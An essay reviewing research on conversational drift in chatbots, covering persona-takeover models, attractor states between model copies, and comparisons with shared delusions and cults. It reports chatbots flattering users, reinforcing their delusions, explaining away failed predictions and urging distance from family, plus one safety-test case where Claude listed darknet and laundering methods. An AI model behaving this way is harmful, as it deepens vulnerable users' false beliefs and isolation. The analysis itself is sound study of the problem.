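Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, offer a theory that covers both the influence of earlier text and the effect of steering. They treat the model as if it were estimating which character is speaking. The model starts with a strong expectation that it's the assistant, and every reply in another character's voice is evidence against this. The log-odds of the other character are:

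log-odds = b + γ × N^(1−α) + a × m

Here b is the starting value, which is negative for a character the model rarely plays. N is the number of examples in the context, and γ (gamma) is the weight of the evidence. The exponent α (alpha) makes each example count for less than the one before. Steering with strength m adds a fixed amount, a × m, which has the same effect as changing b.

With invented values of b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, and no steering, the log-odds after 4 examples are −4 + 2 = −2, which gives the other character a 12 per cent chance. After 16 examples the log-odds are zero, or 50 per cent, and after 64 they are +4, or 98 per cent. The probability rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. If steering towards the assistant subtracts 2 from the log-odds, the probability reaches 50 per cent after 36 examples instead of 16.

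The researchers tested this mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, with up to 128 yes-or-no answers in the voice of characters such as a psychopath or a narcissist. The formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's average behaviour on data they hadn't used to fit it. It also predicted how many examples it would take for the other character to take over.

On this account, a chatbot can change abruptly even when the preceding message is ordinary, because the evidence may have been building up through many small concessions while the replies still looked normal. This could explain why GPT-4o began to escalate rapidly partway through one conversation in the Princeton audit, but the user's increasingly extreme claims could also explain it.

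The formula counts examples without regard to their order, but Simhi and colleagues found that the most recent reply has the most influence, so a version for real conversations, rather than lists of yes-or-no answers, would probably have to give older messages less weight. Bigelow and colleagues also gave the model examples of only one character at a time, and did not measure how much contrary evidence would bring the assistant back. If such evidence simply counted in the other direction, a correction after 64 examples in the invented case would need half their combined weight just to make the assistant as likely as the other character.

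## Two models talking without a human

Bigelow and colleagues propose that a model treats its own earlier replies as evidence about which character is speaking. If so, it might drift without a user's help. In the delusional conversations described so far, a person, or a language model playing one, supplied part of the story. Researchers can remove that influence by connecting two copies of a model, so that each receives the other's messages as if a user had written them.

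### The "spiritual bliss" conversations

Anthropic had two copies of Claude Opus 4 talk to each other and described the results in the model's system card (May 2025), a report on its testing. The researchers gave the copies only a loose prompt, such as "You have complete freedom". The copies usually began with polite greetings. In 90 to 100 per cent of conversations, they soon turned to consciousness and the nature of their own existence. Then they thanked each other profusely, and their language became spiritual or poetic. By turn 30, most conversations had reached themes of cosmic unity or collective consciousness, often with Sanskrit words, emoji and empty space to represent silence. Near the end of one conversation, a copy wrote only "[Perfect stillness]".

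The system card reports that 90 to 100 per cent of conversations turned to the topic of consciousness, but says only that "most" reached cosmic themes. People often attach the higher figure to the wrong stage. The forum post *'Spiritual bliss' attractor state*, for example, says that about 100 per cent of conversations end in bliss.

Anthropic also counted words and emoji in 200 conversations of 30 turns. "Consciousness" appeared in all of them, an average of 96 times each, and "eternal" in all but one. The spiral emoji appeared in only 16.5 per cent of the conversations, and a single conversation contained 2,725 spirals, about nine-tenths of the total. The spiral was therefore much less typical of these exchanges than of the personas that Reddit users were sharing that spring.

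The same state also appeared in automated safety tests that gave Claude a task or role, sometimes a harmful one. About 13 per cent of these interactions reached it within 50 turns. In one, an auditor was trying to draw out dangerous behaviour, and Claude started by listing darknet nodes and ways to launder cryptocurrency and ended with "The gateless gate stands open."

When the two copies could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but they typically stopped before the spiritual stage. The later stages therefore depended partly on a setup that kept the conversation going.

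### Other models end up elsewhere

Anthropic called the state an *attractor*, a term from mathematics for a condition that a process settles into from many different starting points, whether or not anyone intends it to. A marble dropped anywhere in a bowl ends up at the bottom, so the bottom is an attractor.

In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping looked for attractors in debates. They had seven models discuss 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, with one speaker supporting a proposal and the other opposing it. The two speakers were sometimes copies of the same model and sometimes different models. They converted each reply into 384 numbers representing its meaning, adjusted for the topic, and compared where the debates ended.

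Their separation score divides the average squared distance between a model's final replies and those of its nearest neighbour by the spread of the model's own final replies. Every model scored above 1, from 1.50 for Nvidia's Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash, and Ko and Geiping take this to mean that each model has its own region. But the score can't fall below 1, as rearranging the formula shows:

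score = 1 + (neighbour's spread + squared distance between the two centres) ÷ model's own spread

Two models whose final replies were scattered over the same region would score 2. Gemini's 4.08 suggests that its replies occupy a distinct region, though a widely scattered neighbour could also produce that score. Nemotron's 1.50 is hardly evidence of separation.

Other results support the claim better. Repeated runs ended similarly, and the models still diverged when the researchers replaced the opposing roles with neutral ones. The endings were also easy to tell apart by reading. Two copies of GPT-4o mini ended up complimenting each other's commitment, and Nemotron repeated slogans. Claude Haiku 4.5 began commenting on the conversation and tried to interrupt its own pattern.

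When two different models debated, they usually ended closer together than when each debated a copy of itself, by an average of 23.6 per cent. GPT-4.1 nano moved further towards its partners than Claude Haiku did. On a scale from 0, where a model ends as it would with its own copy, to 1, where it ends as its partner would with its own copy, GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.67 and Claude Haiku 0.27.

In a debate about phones in schools, Claude asked Gemini Flash Lite whether they had "actually stress-tested this consensus". Gemini called this "a critical metacognitive insight" and picked up Claude's habit of questioning the discussion, but in doing so it was again agreeing with Claude.

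An informal experiment on the Alignment Forum, *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, found similar differences between models in open conversation. GPT-5.2 designed procedures and kept refining them, while Grok drifted into strings of excited jargon. Even when GPT-5.2 was told not to design frameworks or decision trees, it produced a branching decision system by turn 22.

The same experiment paired Grok with Claude Sonnet, and the result looks much more like a shared belief system. The two models invented a colour called "synchroil", which they described as the colour of AIs recognising each other. They wrote vows to it and a "seed" prompt to pass it on. Sonnet then warned that they were repeating and amplifying their own output, and Grok agreed, but they continued until they were sending each other the line "Synchroil rests." No person had asked for any of this, though the models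 never had to treat the colour as real outside their conversation.

### How a small tendency could grow

*The Claude Bliss Attractor* (Alexander, 2025) attributes the bliss state to a slight bias that builds up through repetition. Alexander compares it to asking ChatGPT to reproduce a photograph, then to reproduce the copy, and so on. After hundreds of rounds, everyone in the picture had become a grotesque caricature of a black person. He suspects that ChatGPT has a bias towards showing diverse people that is too slight to notice in one image. In his account, two copies of Claude in conversation would each return a slightly stronger version of the other's spiritual tendency.

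A simple formula, meant only as an illustration, shows how much this could matter:

strength after n replies = starting strength × rⁿ

Here r is the amplification factor, the amount by which each reply multiplies a tendency in the previous message. Suppose spiritual talk makes up 1 per cent of the first message. If r is 1.1, it makes up 17 per cent after 30 replies and nearly everything after 48. If r is 0.9, it has practically disappeared after 30. But the first reply would contain 1.1 per cent in one case and 0.9 per cent in the other, and no reader could tell them apart, so a test of single replies could easily miss the difference.

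In real conversations the factor won't be constant, and a share can't grow past 100 per cent. But Ko and Geiping's flattery scores did rise during debates for some models and fall for others. GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku and Grok all scored about 0.35 in the early turns. By the late turns GPT-4o mini had risen to 0.53, while Claude Haiku had fallen to 0.17 and Grok to 0.15.

By contrast, the opinions of copies without assigned sides settled at a steady position on each topic instead of becoming more extreme. Amplification therefore seems to describe changes in a model's manner better than changes in its views.

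### Why the spiritual tendency?

The same formula would apply to any slight tendency, so it doesn't explain why the models drift toward consciousness. Alexander attributes this to Claude's default persona. Anthropic trained Claude to be friendly, compassionate, open-minded and curious, and he thinks the character that best fits this description is "kind of a hippie". An interest in consciousness comes with that character, though it would be too faint to detect in an ordinary conversation about flatworm genetics.

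nostalgebraist, whose objection to the word "parasitic" came up earlier, puts more weight on how little of the assistant's character developers ever specified. Ko and Geiping summarise the argument: the model fills the gaps with patterns from its training, and without a human partner it settles into whichever version training reinforced most. Lu and colleagues' finding that some models turn mystical when researchers steer them away from the assistant character points the other way, towards a loss of the default persona rather than an excess of it.

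The vocabulary must come from training data, since a model that had never read about Buddhism could hardly write in its style. But large models learn from broadly similar text, so training data alone doesn't easily explain why GPT-5.2 drafts procedures and Claude falls silent.

The Alignment Forum experiment allows a more direct comparison because it also tested OLMo, an open model whose developers publish versions from different stages of training. After training on example answers, two copies repeated empty assistant phrases to each other. Early in reinforcement learning, they discussed physics and gene editing. By step 2,300, four of the five conversations had become quiet, meditative exchanges such as "Just being. Together." This suggests that the later stages of training changed how the conversations ended, but the result is not firm because there were only five conversations per version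 and no consistent ending across OLMo's versions.

A persona specific to Anthropic can't fully explain the bliss state either. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026, *Worldviews in Large Language Models*) ran open-ended, 60-message conversations between copies of seven models. Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite reached the bliss state within the first half, while Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT-4.1 nano mostly did not. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also classified the stage each conversation had reached, so these results depend on the judgment of one of the tested models.

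The researchers then left the finished conversations in context and asked the models about their view of the world. The models became less inclined to explain the world mechanically and more inclined to call nature conscious. They also answered dangerous scientific requests safely more often, which suggests that drift doesn't always weaken a model's caution. The spiritual content may have contributed little to this, because a conversation about arithmetic also made DeepSeek's answers safer. The requests came from a test of hazardous knowledge, which doesn't measure whether a model would tell a user that the universe had chosen him.

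### Later Claude models

The behaviour seems to have changed in Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic tested in 2026 but did not release to the public. *Section 7*, an outside summary of part of its system card, reports that conversations between copies centred most often on uncertainty (50 per cent) rather than consciousness. *Section 5*, from the same set of summaries, lists less spiritual behaviour than in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Training may have weakened this attractor, but according to *Section 7*, 55 per cent of the conversations still ended with the copies talking in circles about their inability to finish.

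The summary also describes conversations in which a person repeatedly sent Mythos Preview only "hi". After about seven confused replies, the model started inventing serial stories, which it elaborated for 50 to 100 turns before its replies shrank to a single emoji or "hi". In one story, eleven animals confronted "Lord Bye-ron, the Ungreeter". The person contributed no ideas or enthusiasm, so the model had only its own earlier replies to build on.

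### The lobster religion on Moltbook

In January 2026, agents on Moltbook appeared to found a religion called Crustafarianism, based on lobsters and the shedding of shells. People were probably involved, so it isn't clear evidence that models escalate together on their own.

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used the timing of posts to look for human involvement. The agents' software activates them at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, and a person who tells an agent to post disrupts that pattern. Among 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 54.8 per cent had the irregular timing Li associates with human influence, and 15.3 per cent had clearly regular timing. The first Crustafarian post came from an account with irregular timing. The religion's share of posts fell from 0.51 to 0.18 per cent after a 44-hour shutdown that required owners to reconnect their agents.

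None of this identifies who wrote the first post. An agent might post irregularly because it often has nothing to post, and interest in a joke about lobsters can fade within a week. Li also describes the restart inconsistently, saying in one passage that the irregular accounts returned first and in another that the regular ones did.

The platform's design is a stronger reason for doubt. Li cites a 404 Media investigation that found people could post directly as any agent. *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that owners also write the files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. In interviews for *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026), users said they influenced their agents mainly through such material and instructions, and less by controlling individual posts. An agent could have written every word of a sermon on a subject its owner had chosen, so Crustafarianism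 can't show what models do when left alone.

### What a person changes

The laboratory conversations between two models show that escalation doesn't require a deluded or suggestible person, but not how often it happens when such a person is involved. Two copies of a model share the same biases, so they tend to reinforce the same ideas, while a person's interests usually lead the conversation elsewhere.

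Anthropic's system card allows a rough comparison with conversations between the model and real users. The company searched 250,000 of these, all with an early version of Claude Opus 4, for signs of extreme happiness in the model's replies, and found 1,787 conversations that had them. Excited explorations of consciousness made up 3.87 per cent of those, or about 70 conversations. The search would have missed calmer discussions of consciousness, but 70 of 250,000 is far below the 90 to 100 per cent found when two models talked to each other.

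Most people open a chatbot for a purpose, such as fixing a spreadsheet, and leave when they have achieved it. They also get tired or bored, and they have knowledge the model lacks. A language model playing the user may have no purpose of its own, never tire or get bored, and have no knowledge that the other model lacks. When the Alignment Forum experiment had one copy of Grok play a bored office worker, the conversation moved from pivot tables to fantasy football and video games, and both sides wrote in capital letters with growing excitement. Simulated users in other studies may also follow a chatbot further than many real people would.

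The amplification formula also suggests that even a fairly sceptical user could be drawn in, if the conversation is long enough and the model amplifies a tendency more than the user tones it down. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the model multiplies the tendency by 1.2 in each reply and the user tones it down to 0.9 of what they read. Each exchange then multiplies it by 1.08, and 1 per cent becomes 47 per cent after 50 exchanges. If the user tones it down to 0.8 instead, each exchange multiplies it by 0.96 and it fades away.

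New facts can interrupt the growth of a shared belief, as Gemini's assessment did for Allan Brooks, but they can also reinforce it. When Brooks wrote to security agencies and they didn't answer, ChatGPT had a new event to explain. By contrast, nothing happens outside the conversation when two copies of Claude fall silent.

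## Shared delusions and cults among people

Writers on delusional spirals with chatbots usually compare them to cults and to delusions shared by people who live closely together. How useful these comparisons are depends on the research on people, some of which is weaker than its reputation suggests.

### Folie à deux

The French psychiatrists Charles Lasègue and Jules Falret named folie à deux in 1877. In their account, the more intelligent and forceful of two people creates a delusion and gradually imposes it on the other, who is passive. The two live closely together for a long time, cut off from outsiders. The delusion involves something possible that the passive partner already hopes for or fears, such as an inheritance that relatives might have stolen.

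Lasègue and Falret noticed that the passive partner objects at first, and that these objections lead the other partner to drop the wildest parts of the delusion and tidy up the rest, until both can defend it. They thought the passive partner was only "absurdly credulous", not truly psychotic (quoted in *Crime and Folie À Deux*, 2018). If so, separating the two should be enough to cure the passive partner.

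In 1942 the psychiatrist Alexander Gralnick reviewed 103 published cases and sorted them into four types.

| Type | How two people come to share the delusion |
|---|---|
| Imposed | A dominant partner passes it to a healthier one, who usually gives it up after separation |
| Simultaneous | Two predisposed people develop it at about the same time |
| Communicated | The second person resists for a long time, then adopts it and keeps it even after separation |
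| Induced | Someone who is already delusional takes on further delusions from another patient |

Andrea, Zsuzsanna and Ibolya Anna (2026), in *Folie à deux*, describe a recent imposed case. A 68-year-old Hungarian woman and her 38-year-old son lived together in rural isolation, shared delusions about their bodies, and lost weight because they refused solid food.

*The nosological significance of Folie à Deux* (Arnone, Patel and Tan, 2006) compared 42 pairs from reports published between 1993 and 2005 with 61 pairs that an earlier review had collected from the preceding half-century. Social isolation appeared in 64.3 per cent of the newer cases and 84 per cent of the older ones. Neither figure has a comparison group, such as couples of the same age in which only one partner was delusional. Doctors who have learned that isolation is part of the syndrome are also more likely to look for it and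 to publish cases that have it.

The second partner often had another diagnosis, such as schizophrenia or depression. This was true of 28.6 per cent in the newer cases and 89 per cent in the older ones. Arnone and colleagues suggest that many of these people would have become ill anyway, and that living with a delusional relative only affected when they did. Clinicians similarly question whether chatbots cause illness or only affect when it begins.

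Separation has a mixed record. Of the 42 second partners, eight were treated with separation alone and 13 with separation and medication. Arnone and colleagues conclude that separation is often not enough, and Kumar, Subramanyam and colleagues (2005), in another review titled *Folie à deux*, report that most patients need several treatments. But the treatment figures cover only what doctors prescribed, so they do not show how many patients recovered. A doctor who prescribes an antipsychotic in the first week cannot learn whether separation alone would have worked. Arnone and colleagues cite their own earlier work in which symptoms outlasted the separation, so it fails for some people, though nobody has a good estimate of how many.

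### Which partner is the chatbot?

Dohnány and colleagues named their simulation of paranoid users after folie à deux, but it isn't obvious whether the user or the chatbot would be the active partner. The chatbot often starts out passive, adopting a suspicion that the user brings. In Allan Brooks's case, however, ChatGPT soon contributed the larger claims, including the one about breaking encryption. The donated logs also show influence in both directions, so dividing the pair into one active and one passive partner describes these conversations poorly.

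Lasègue and Falret's remark about objections fits better. Shah and Morrin read the ChatGPT transcript of their patient, who became manic after taking psilocybin and other drugs. When he asked whether he had created a parallel universe, ChatGPT said that he had, then explained that the change was in his perception, which made reality feel "upgraded". This explanation looks like a correction, but it left him with a version of the idea that is much easier to defend. Elsewhere in the conversation, ChatGPT gave him sound advice to sleep, not to leave his job without a plan, and not to release an unedited two-hour recording of his thoughts. By making a source seem careful, such advice can make its praise more believable.

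Separating a user from a chatbot also differs from separating two people. A new chat with memory off carries over nothing from the old conversation, so the model immediately returns to its defaults, as no human partner could, but the user still remembers everything. Shah and Morrin's patient had a hospital care plan that included "no ChatGPT", and he improved over the following two weeks. He was also taking an antipsychotic, sleeping again and no longer using drugs. Later he refused the antipsychotic and kept improving with little chatbot use, but he had stopped using drugs weeks earlier. One case can't show which of these changes helped.

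### How groups gain and keep members

The sociologists John Lofland and Rodney Stark studied a small Californian group, an early branch of what became the Unification Church, as it tried to recruit members. In *Becoming a World-Saver* (1965) they proposed seven conditions for full conversion. Future converts feel a lasting, acute tension, are used to solving problems in religious terms, and see themselves as religious seekers. They meet the group at a turning point in life, such as a divorce or a lost job. They form a close bond with a member, have few ties outside the group or lose the ones they have, and spend a lot of time with other members.

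Each condition reduces the number of people who might convert. Someone who meets the first six but not the last might agree with the doctrine without doing anything for it. Lofland and Stark called such people verbal converts.

Some parts of the model have held up better than others. In 1980, David Snow and Cynthia Phillips compared it with conversions to a Buddhist movement in America and concluded that only the personal bond and the intensive contact were essential. They also pointed out that converts learn to retell their past in the group's terms, so a convert may remember years of tension that he would not have reported before joining.

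Robert Jay Lifton, a psychiatrist, worked on a much harsher setting. For *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961) he interviewed 25 Westerners and 15 Chinese people who had been through Communist "thought reform", many of them in prison. He drew eight criteria from their accounts:

- control of what people can read, hear and say to each other
- staged events that seem to reveal a higher purpose
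- a demand for purity
- compulsory confession
- a doctrine that nobody may question
- loaded language
- doctrine placed above personal experience
- a claim to decide who deserves to exist

Loaded language is the one of Lifton's criteria that people most often apply to chatbots. He meant a jargon of short, final-sounding phrases that end a line of thought, so that people can dismiss an objection by calling it "bourgeois". Another criterion, doctrine above experience, means that when someone's memory or feelings contradict the teaching, the group assumes the person is wrong. For example, a prisoner who remembers treating patients kindly learns to describe this as spying.

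In *Bounded Choice* (2004), the sociologist Janja Lalich asked why intelligent people stay in such groups when no guards or locked doors keep them there. She studied two groups and had spent about ten years in one of them, the Democratic Workers Party, a Marxist organisation in California. The other was Heaven's Gate, whose members killed themselves in 1997 because they expected to leave for a spacecraft. She describes a closed system with four parts: a charismatic leader, a belief that promises total transformation, explicit rules, and quieter pressure from other members. People in this system still weigh their options and choose, but only among options that the belief makes thinkable. A member who regards the body as a disposable container can see suicide as the reasonable next step.

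These frameworks organise what former members and prisoners reported. They don't measure how much each part contributes. An army or a demanding start-up would also meet several of Lifton's criteria. The frameworks are useful as a list of features to look for in a transcript, but finding those features does not show that they caused anything.

### When Prophecy Fails

The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter seemed to offer firmer evidence, from a prediction they made in advance and tested on a real group. In 1954 Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, believed that extraterrestrials were sending her messages through automatic writing, in which a spirit supposedly guides the hand. According to the messages, a flood would devastate North America on 21 December and flying saucers would rescue the believers beforehand. Her main followers were Charles Laughead,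 a physician, and his wife Lillian. The psychologists and their paid observers joined the group by pretending to believe.

They expected the prophecy's failure to make committed members recruit harder. Their theory predicted this only if members held the belief with conviction, had done something for it that they could not easily undo, faced an undeniable failure, and had other believers around them. Giving up the belief would then be painful, and every new convert would make the belief feel more likely to be right.

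*When Prophecy Fails* (1956) reports that no saucer came, and that early on 21 December Martin wrote down a new message, which said the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. The book says that members who had been turning reporters away then telephoned the newspapers. Festinger explained this behavior with the idea that people are uncomfortable holding conflicting beliefs and will change one of them, or look for support, to relieve the discomfort. He built the theory of cognitive dissonance on this idea.

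### What the archive showed

Thomas Kelly, an independent scholar, compared *When Prophecy Fails* with Festinger's newly unsealed papers and with UFO magazines of the time. In *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (Kelly, 2025), he argues that the book's main claims are false and that its authors knew this.

The psychologists described only a brief burst of recruiting in August and September 1954, but Martin's messages included instructions to spread the news from April onwards. They wrote that no publication printed Laughead's letter announcing the prophecy, but Kelly found it in the September issue of *Roundhouse*, a UFO magazine. The group also planned a book of Martin's teachings. The psychologists also judged similar events differently. They included Martin's lecture of over an hour to a salesman of cemetery plots in early December in a period of little recruiting, but used her hour-and-a-half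 lecture to an Air Force sergeant on 18 December as an example of energetic recruiting.

The researchers' own notes are more damaging. The group revered Riecken as "Brother Henry", and Martin told him he was a favourite son of God. On the night the prophecy failed, Riecken pressed members to admit it and called Martin's first attempt at an explanation "pretty dense all right". He then walked out. Laughead followed, and Riecken asked him for help with his doubts. Laughead said, in part, "I can't afford to doubt. I have to believe". Riecken went back inside and announced that his doubts were gone. Festinger noted that Martin "brightened up fantastically" and began to write. She wrote the message saying that the flood had been called off.

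Another observer, Liz Williams, had won the Laugheads' trust by inventing a dream in which a luminous man saved her from a flood. Martin treated arrivals like hers as independent confirmation. The authors and their observers made up about a third of the membership, according to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, so much of the support around the believers came from people who didn't share their beliefs.

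The group did not last. An observer who visited on Christmas Day saw "no recruitment process as such". In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected a physical rescue. Kelly found no mention of the flood prophecy or the Christmas message in 24 later volumes of her teachings. Other researchers had already looked for the predicted surge of recruiting and not found it. They included Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden, who studied a Pentecostal group in 1962.

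Some of Kelly's evidence is less clear than he suggests. He cites Riecken's note of 18 December, about "a great deal of proselytizing", as evidence of recruiting before the failure, but the saucers had already failed to arrive once by then. The messages and letters from the spring and summer don't have this problem. Laughead told the same magazine that "maybe it was our spirits that were lifted". Kelly treats this as backtracking, but it is also the kind of reinterpretation that would protect a belief from failure. Martin may have left the prophecy out of her later books because it embarrassed her, or because she had moved on to other messages.

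Aaron Gulyas, a historian of UFO beliefs, told The Debrief that Kelly focused too narrowly on recruiting, because Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFOs in general after the prophecy failed. Kelly had already argued in his paper that the psychologists' own standard required belief in that particular prophecy to survive. The Millerites, who expected Christ's return in 1844, did not have to give up Christianity when he failed to come. Gulyas also thinks the study's flaws do less harm to the theory of dissonance than Kelly supposes. That seems right, since most of the evidence for the theory comes from later laboratory experiments, although their replication is also disputed.

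A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *debunking when prophecy fails* joked that Festinger and his colleagues had behaved as their own theory predicts, by vigorously promoting their prediction after it failed. The comparison is weaker if they knowingly misreported the evidence, as Kelly argues, because they may then have been protecting their careers rather than a belief.

Kelly accepts that members kept up the belief for a few days, so the case still shows that people can produce a new explanation within hours of a failure and hold it for a short time. It no longer supports the claim that failure makes believers recruit harder, or that a refuted belief normally survives. Kelly's review of such groups suggests that refuted beliefs often do not survive, and that earlier writers overlooked this because groups that fell apart left less to study.

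The discredited part is also the closest parallel to a chatbot. Riecken did not share the belief but spoke as if he did, and his reassurance helped Martin replace a failed claim with a new one. ChatGPT reassured Brooks in the same way whenever he asked for a reality check.

### Where chatbot cases resemble these groups

A *private vocabulary* is easy to find in the transcripts, such as "chronoarithmics" or the resonance talk of Spiral users. Research on ordinary conversations shows how such words could spread between a person and a model. Augustin and colleagues summarise a study of 1,319 conversations with GPT-4o. The model adapted to the user's language mostly in response to the first message, while users moved towards the model's style gradually. In a second study, of 8,011 conversations with people from 75 countries, chatbots adapted more than their users did, though it tested old models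 such as GPT-4 and Claude 2.

Lifton also claimed that a group's private vocabulary stops people from thinking, but nobody has tested this on chatbot users. Sailors and physicists have private vocabularies too, and they can still change their minds. Researchers could ask users to explain their theory to a stranger in plain words, then measure whether they found it less convincing.

The evidence on the effects of praise is better for chatbots than for cults. Lofland returned to the Unification Church in 1977 and described weekends when members surrounded newcomers with affection, but he could not compare them with weekends that lacked it. Experimenters can vary a chatbot's behavior, and Shah and Morrin cite work in which sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and made them overconfident.

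In Lifton's accounts, people had to earn approval by confessing, and approval alternated with accusation. ChatGPT, by contrast, praised Shah and Morrin's patient without requiring anything of him. When he wondered whether his insights could make him a billionaire, it replied, "You have a billion-pound brain".

*Gradual commitment* appears in Brooks's case, where a question about pi led to a subscription, then sleepless nights, then letters to security agencies. Laughead had lost his job over the prophecy and said he had cut every tie. People who have given up that much have an obvious reason to go on believing. The order of events is clear from the transcripts, but no study of chatbot users has separated the effect of earlier sacrifices from the effect of the next persuasive reply.

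The idea applies only to the user, since a model has given up no job and has no reputation to protect. A model's earlier replies make similar ones more likely because they are in its context. The result resembles loyalty to a position, although the model would lose nothing by abandoning it.

*Isolation* appears in all the human research, and press reports describe chatbots that advised users to see less of their family and friends. But isolation may come after the belief as well as before it. Shah and Morrin's patient had a partner and a friend close enough to bring him to hospital. He recalled that he "started ignoring all advice from my family, friends, and doctors" as the conversation went on. Brooks had a brother who told him plainly what was wrong. Evidently, a person does not have to live alone to develop such beliefs. Both men stopped giving any weight to other people's opinions, which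 is harder to measure than whether someone lives alone.

The weakest comparison, though probably the most popular, concerns failed predictions. ChatGPT explained the agencies' silence as proof of how serious Brooks's discovery was, and Martin explained the missing flood as a reward. Both explanations are documented. But *When Prophecy Fails* doesn't establish what usually happens after a prediction fails, and it doesn't support the idea that Spiral users post manifestos because events have disappointed them. Lopez's cases include no clear, dated prediction. A chatbot can supply an excuse faster than Martin, who needed several hours and a psychologist's help, but whether this makes beliefs last longer is an open question.

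### Where they differ

A cult has a doctrine before a new member arrives. The prisoners Lifton studied and Lalich's comrades had to learn a set doctrine that didn't change when they objected. Chatbots have no settled doctrine. They helped Brooks with mathematics, Lee with his simulated universe and other users with awakened machines, and each belief developed from what the user had brought to the conversation. Spiral personas are a partial exception, since people who had never met received similar ideas.

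Martin's followers also depended on her for messages, whereas a chatbot usually follows its user's lead. Lifton's criterion of doctrine above experience describes how the teaching in the prisons overruled a person's own impressions. In most chatbot cases, the model's replies affirmed users' impressions and encouraged them to disregard everyone else's objections. This is almost the opposite process, even if both end with a belief that outside evidence can't change.

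Cults need recruits to survive and rely on members for money and labour, whereas a chatbot needs no followers. The company that sells it earns money from heavy use, but there is no congregation for a new believer to join. This makes it hard to apply either Lalich's model, which relies on pressure from other members, or Festinger's, which requires social support. The user's support comes only from the chatbot, which is always available; Shah and Morrin's patient described the conversation as "never-ending because the computer can always reply".

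The idea of a distributed delusion, which Osler applied to Chail, describes this without calling the chatbot a leader. People's thinking depends more on an outside aid the more they trust it, the more easily they can reach it, the more closely it fits them personally, and the more information passes back and forth. A tourist's metro map scores low on these measures, while a notebook that replaces a failing memory scores high. A chatbot that someone talks to for fourteen hours a day would score high on all four. A prophet with a few dozen followers is less available to each of them, because she has to divide her attention and needs to sleep.

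A cult leader who gives up the belief has to do so in front of people who built their lives on it. A chatbot may stop affirming the belief as soon as the user opens a new chat, with no sign that it ever did. This could help users with doubts, because they can find the contradiction. It may partly explain why Brooks could leave after one conversation with Gemini, while members of the Democratic Workers Party stayed for years. Brooks also had much less to lose, since he still had his brother, while someone who quits a cult can lose friends, work and a home on the same day. That explanation is only a guess from a handful of cases, and it would fit poorly for users who had fallen in love with the chatbot.

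## Reminders, resets and turn limits

A chatbot may drop a false belief as soon as the user opens a new chat, but people deep in a spiral rarely open one to check. Companies and researchers have therefore tried to correct ongoing conversations. The remedies in this section change only the text that the model or the user reads, so they work on any chatbot and take effect immediately, whereas activation capping and retraining change the model or its computations.

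### Bing's five-turn limit

Microsoft opened a chat version of its search engine, Bing, to testers in February 2023. A conversation with it unsettled New York Times columnist Kevin Roose so much that he couldn't sleep, according to GeekWire. Microsoft said in *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week of testing, that Bing could become repetitive or adopt the wrong tone in sessions of 15 or more questions. Microsoft suggested this happened because very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and because the model sometimes copied the tone of the questions. Copying the user's tone can lead a model astray within a few messages, though a long session gives it more chances.

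Two days later, Microsoft limited each session to five turns and each user to 50 turns a day, counting a question and its reply as one turn. After the fifth turn, the user had to start a new topic and clear the context by clicking a picture of a broom, which left Bing with none of the old conversation to continue. The announcement, also titled *The new Bing & Edge*, said the context was cleared "so the model won't get confused".

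The limit was a third of the length at which Microsoft had seen trouble, so it also cut off many harmless conversations. The company defended it by saying that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns, and that only about 1 per cent of conversations had 50 or more messages. But 50 messages are 25 turns, so the second figure doesn't show how many people needed six or twelve turns.

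Many users wanted longer chats back, and within five days Microsoft had raised the limit to six turns a session and 60 a day, according to its post *The new Bing and Edge*. In April, Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), a description of its safety measures, still listed the cap as a remedy for "conversational drift". By June the limit was 30 turns, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* (2023). That was twice the length at which the trouble had first appeared, so Microsoft was either relying on other safeguards by then or accepting more risk. The announcements don't give rates of drift before and after the cap, so it's impossible to tell how much it helped.

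A limit of 30 turns would have stopped the longest conversation in the donated logs, which had 5,067 messages, near its beginning. But half the conversations in those logs had 14 messages or fewer, and many would have fit within even a seven-turn limit. A user can also keep a spiral going without reaching the limit by starting a new conversation every evening with the same theory, or by pasting in the same persona.

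### Claude's long-conversation reminders

In 2025 Anthropic tried adding text to long conversations with Claude instead of removing it. Its software attached a block of instructions, known as the long-conversation reminder, to the end of the user's message. Users didn't see the reminder in their messages, but they found parts of it repeated in the reasoning that Claude displayed before answering.

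UX Magazine quotes some of the wording. Claude was told never to begin by calling a question or idea good, fascinating or profound, and to evaluate theories critically instead of automatically agreeing. If it noticed signs of "mania, psychosis, dissociation, or loss of attachment with reality", it was to avoid reinforcing the beliefs involved.

A reminder's position matters as well as its content. By the two-hundredth message, the opening instructions are far back in the conversation, and the model's own replies, which may be full of praise, come after them. A reminder puts the instructions next to the message the model is about to answer. Ding and colleagues found that even a short reminder largely restored a model's usual manner after a long coding session.

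People mostly complained that the length of the conversation triggered the reminder, regardless of what the user had said. Someone revising the twentieth chapter of a novel got the same reminder as someone who had come to believe he was a prophet. UX Magazine compares the effect to telling staff who are serving a customer to stop being friendly and "Be suspicious". A model just told to look for mania may also mistake ordinary excitement for a symptom. These complaints come from people who noticed the change and disliked it, so they don't show how often the reminder spoiled a harmless conversation or stopped a harmful one.

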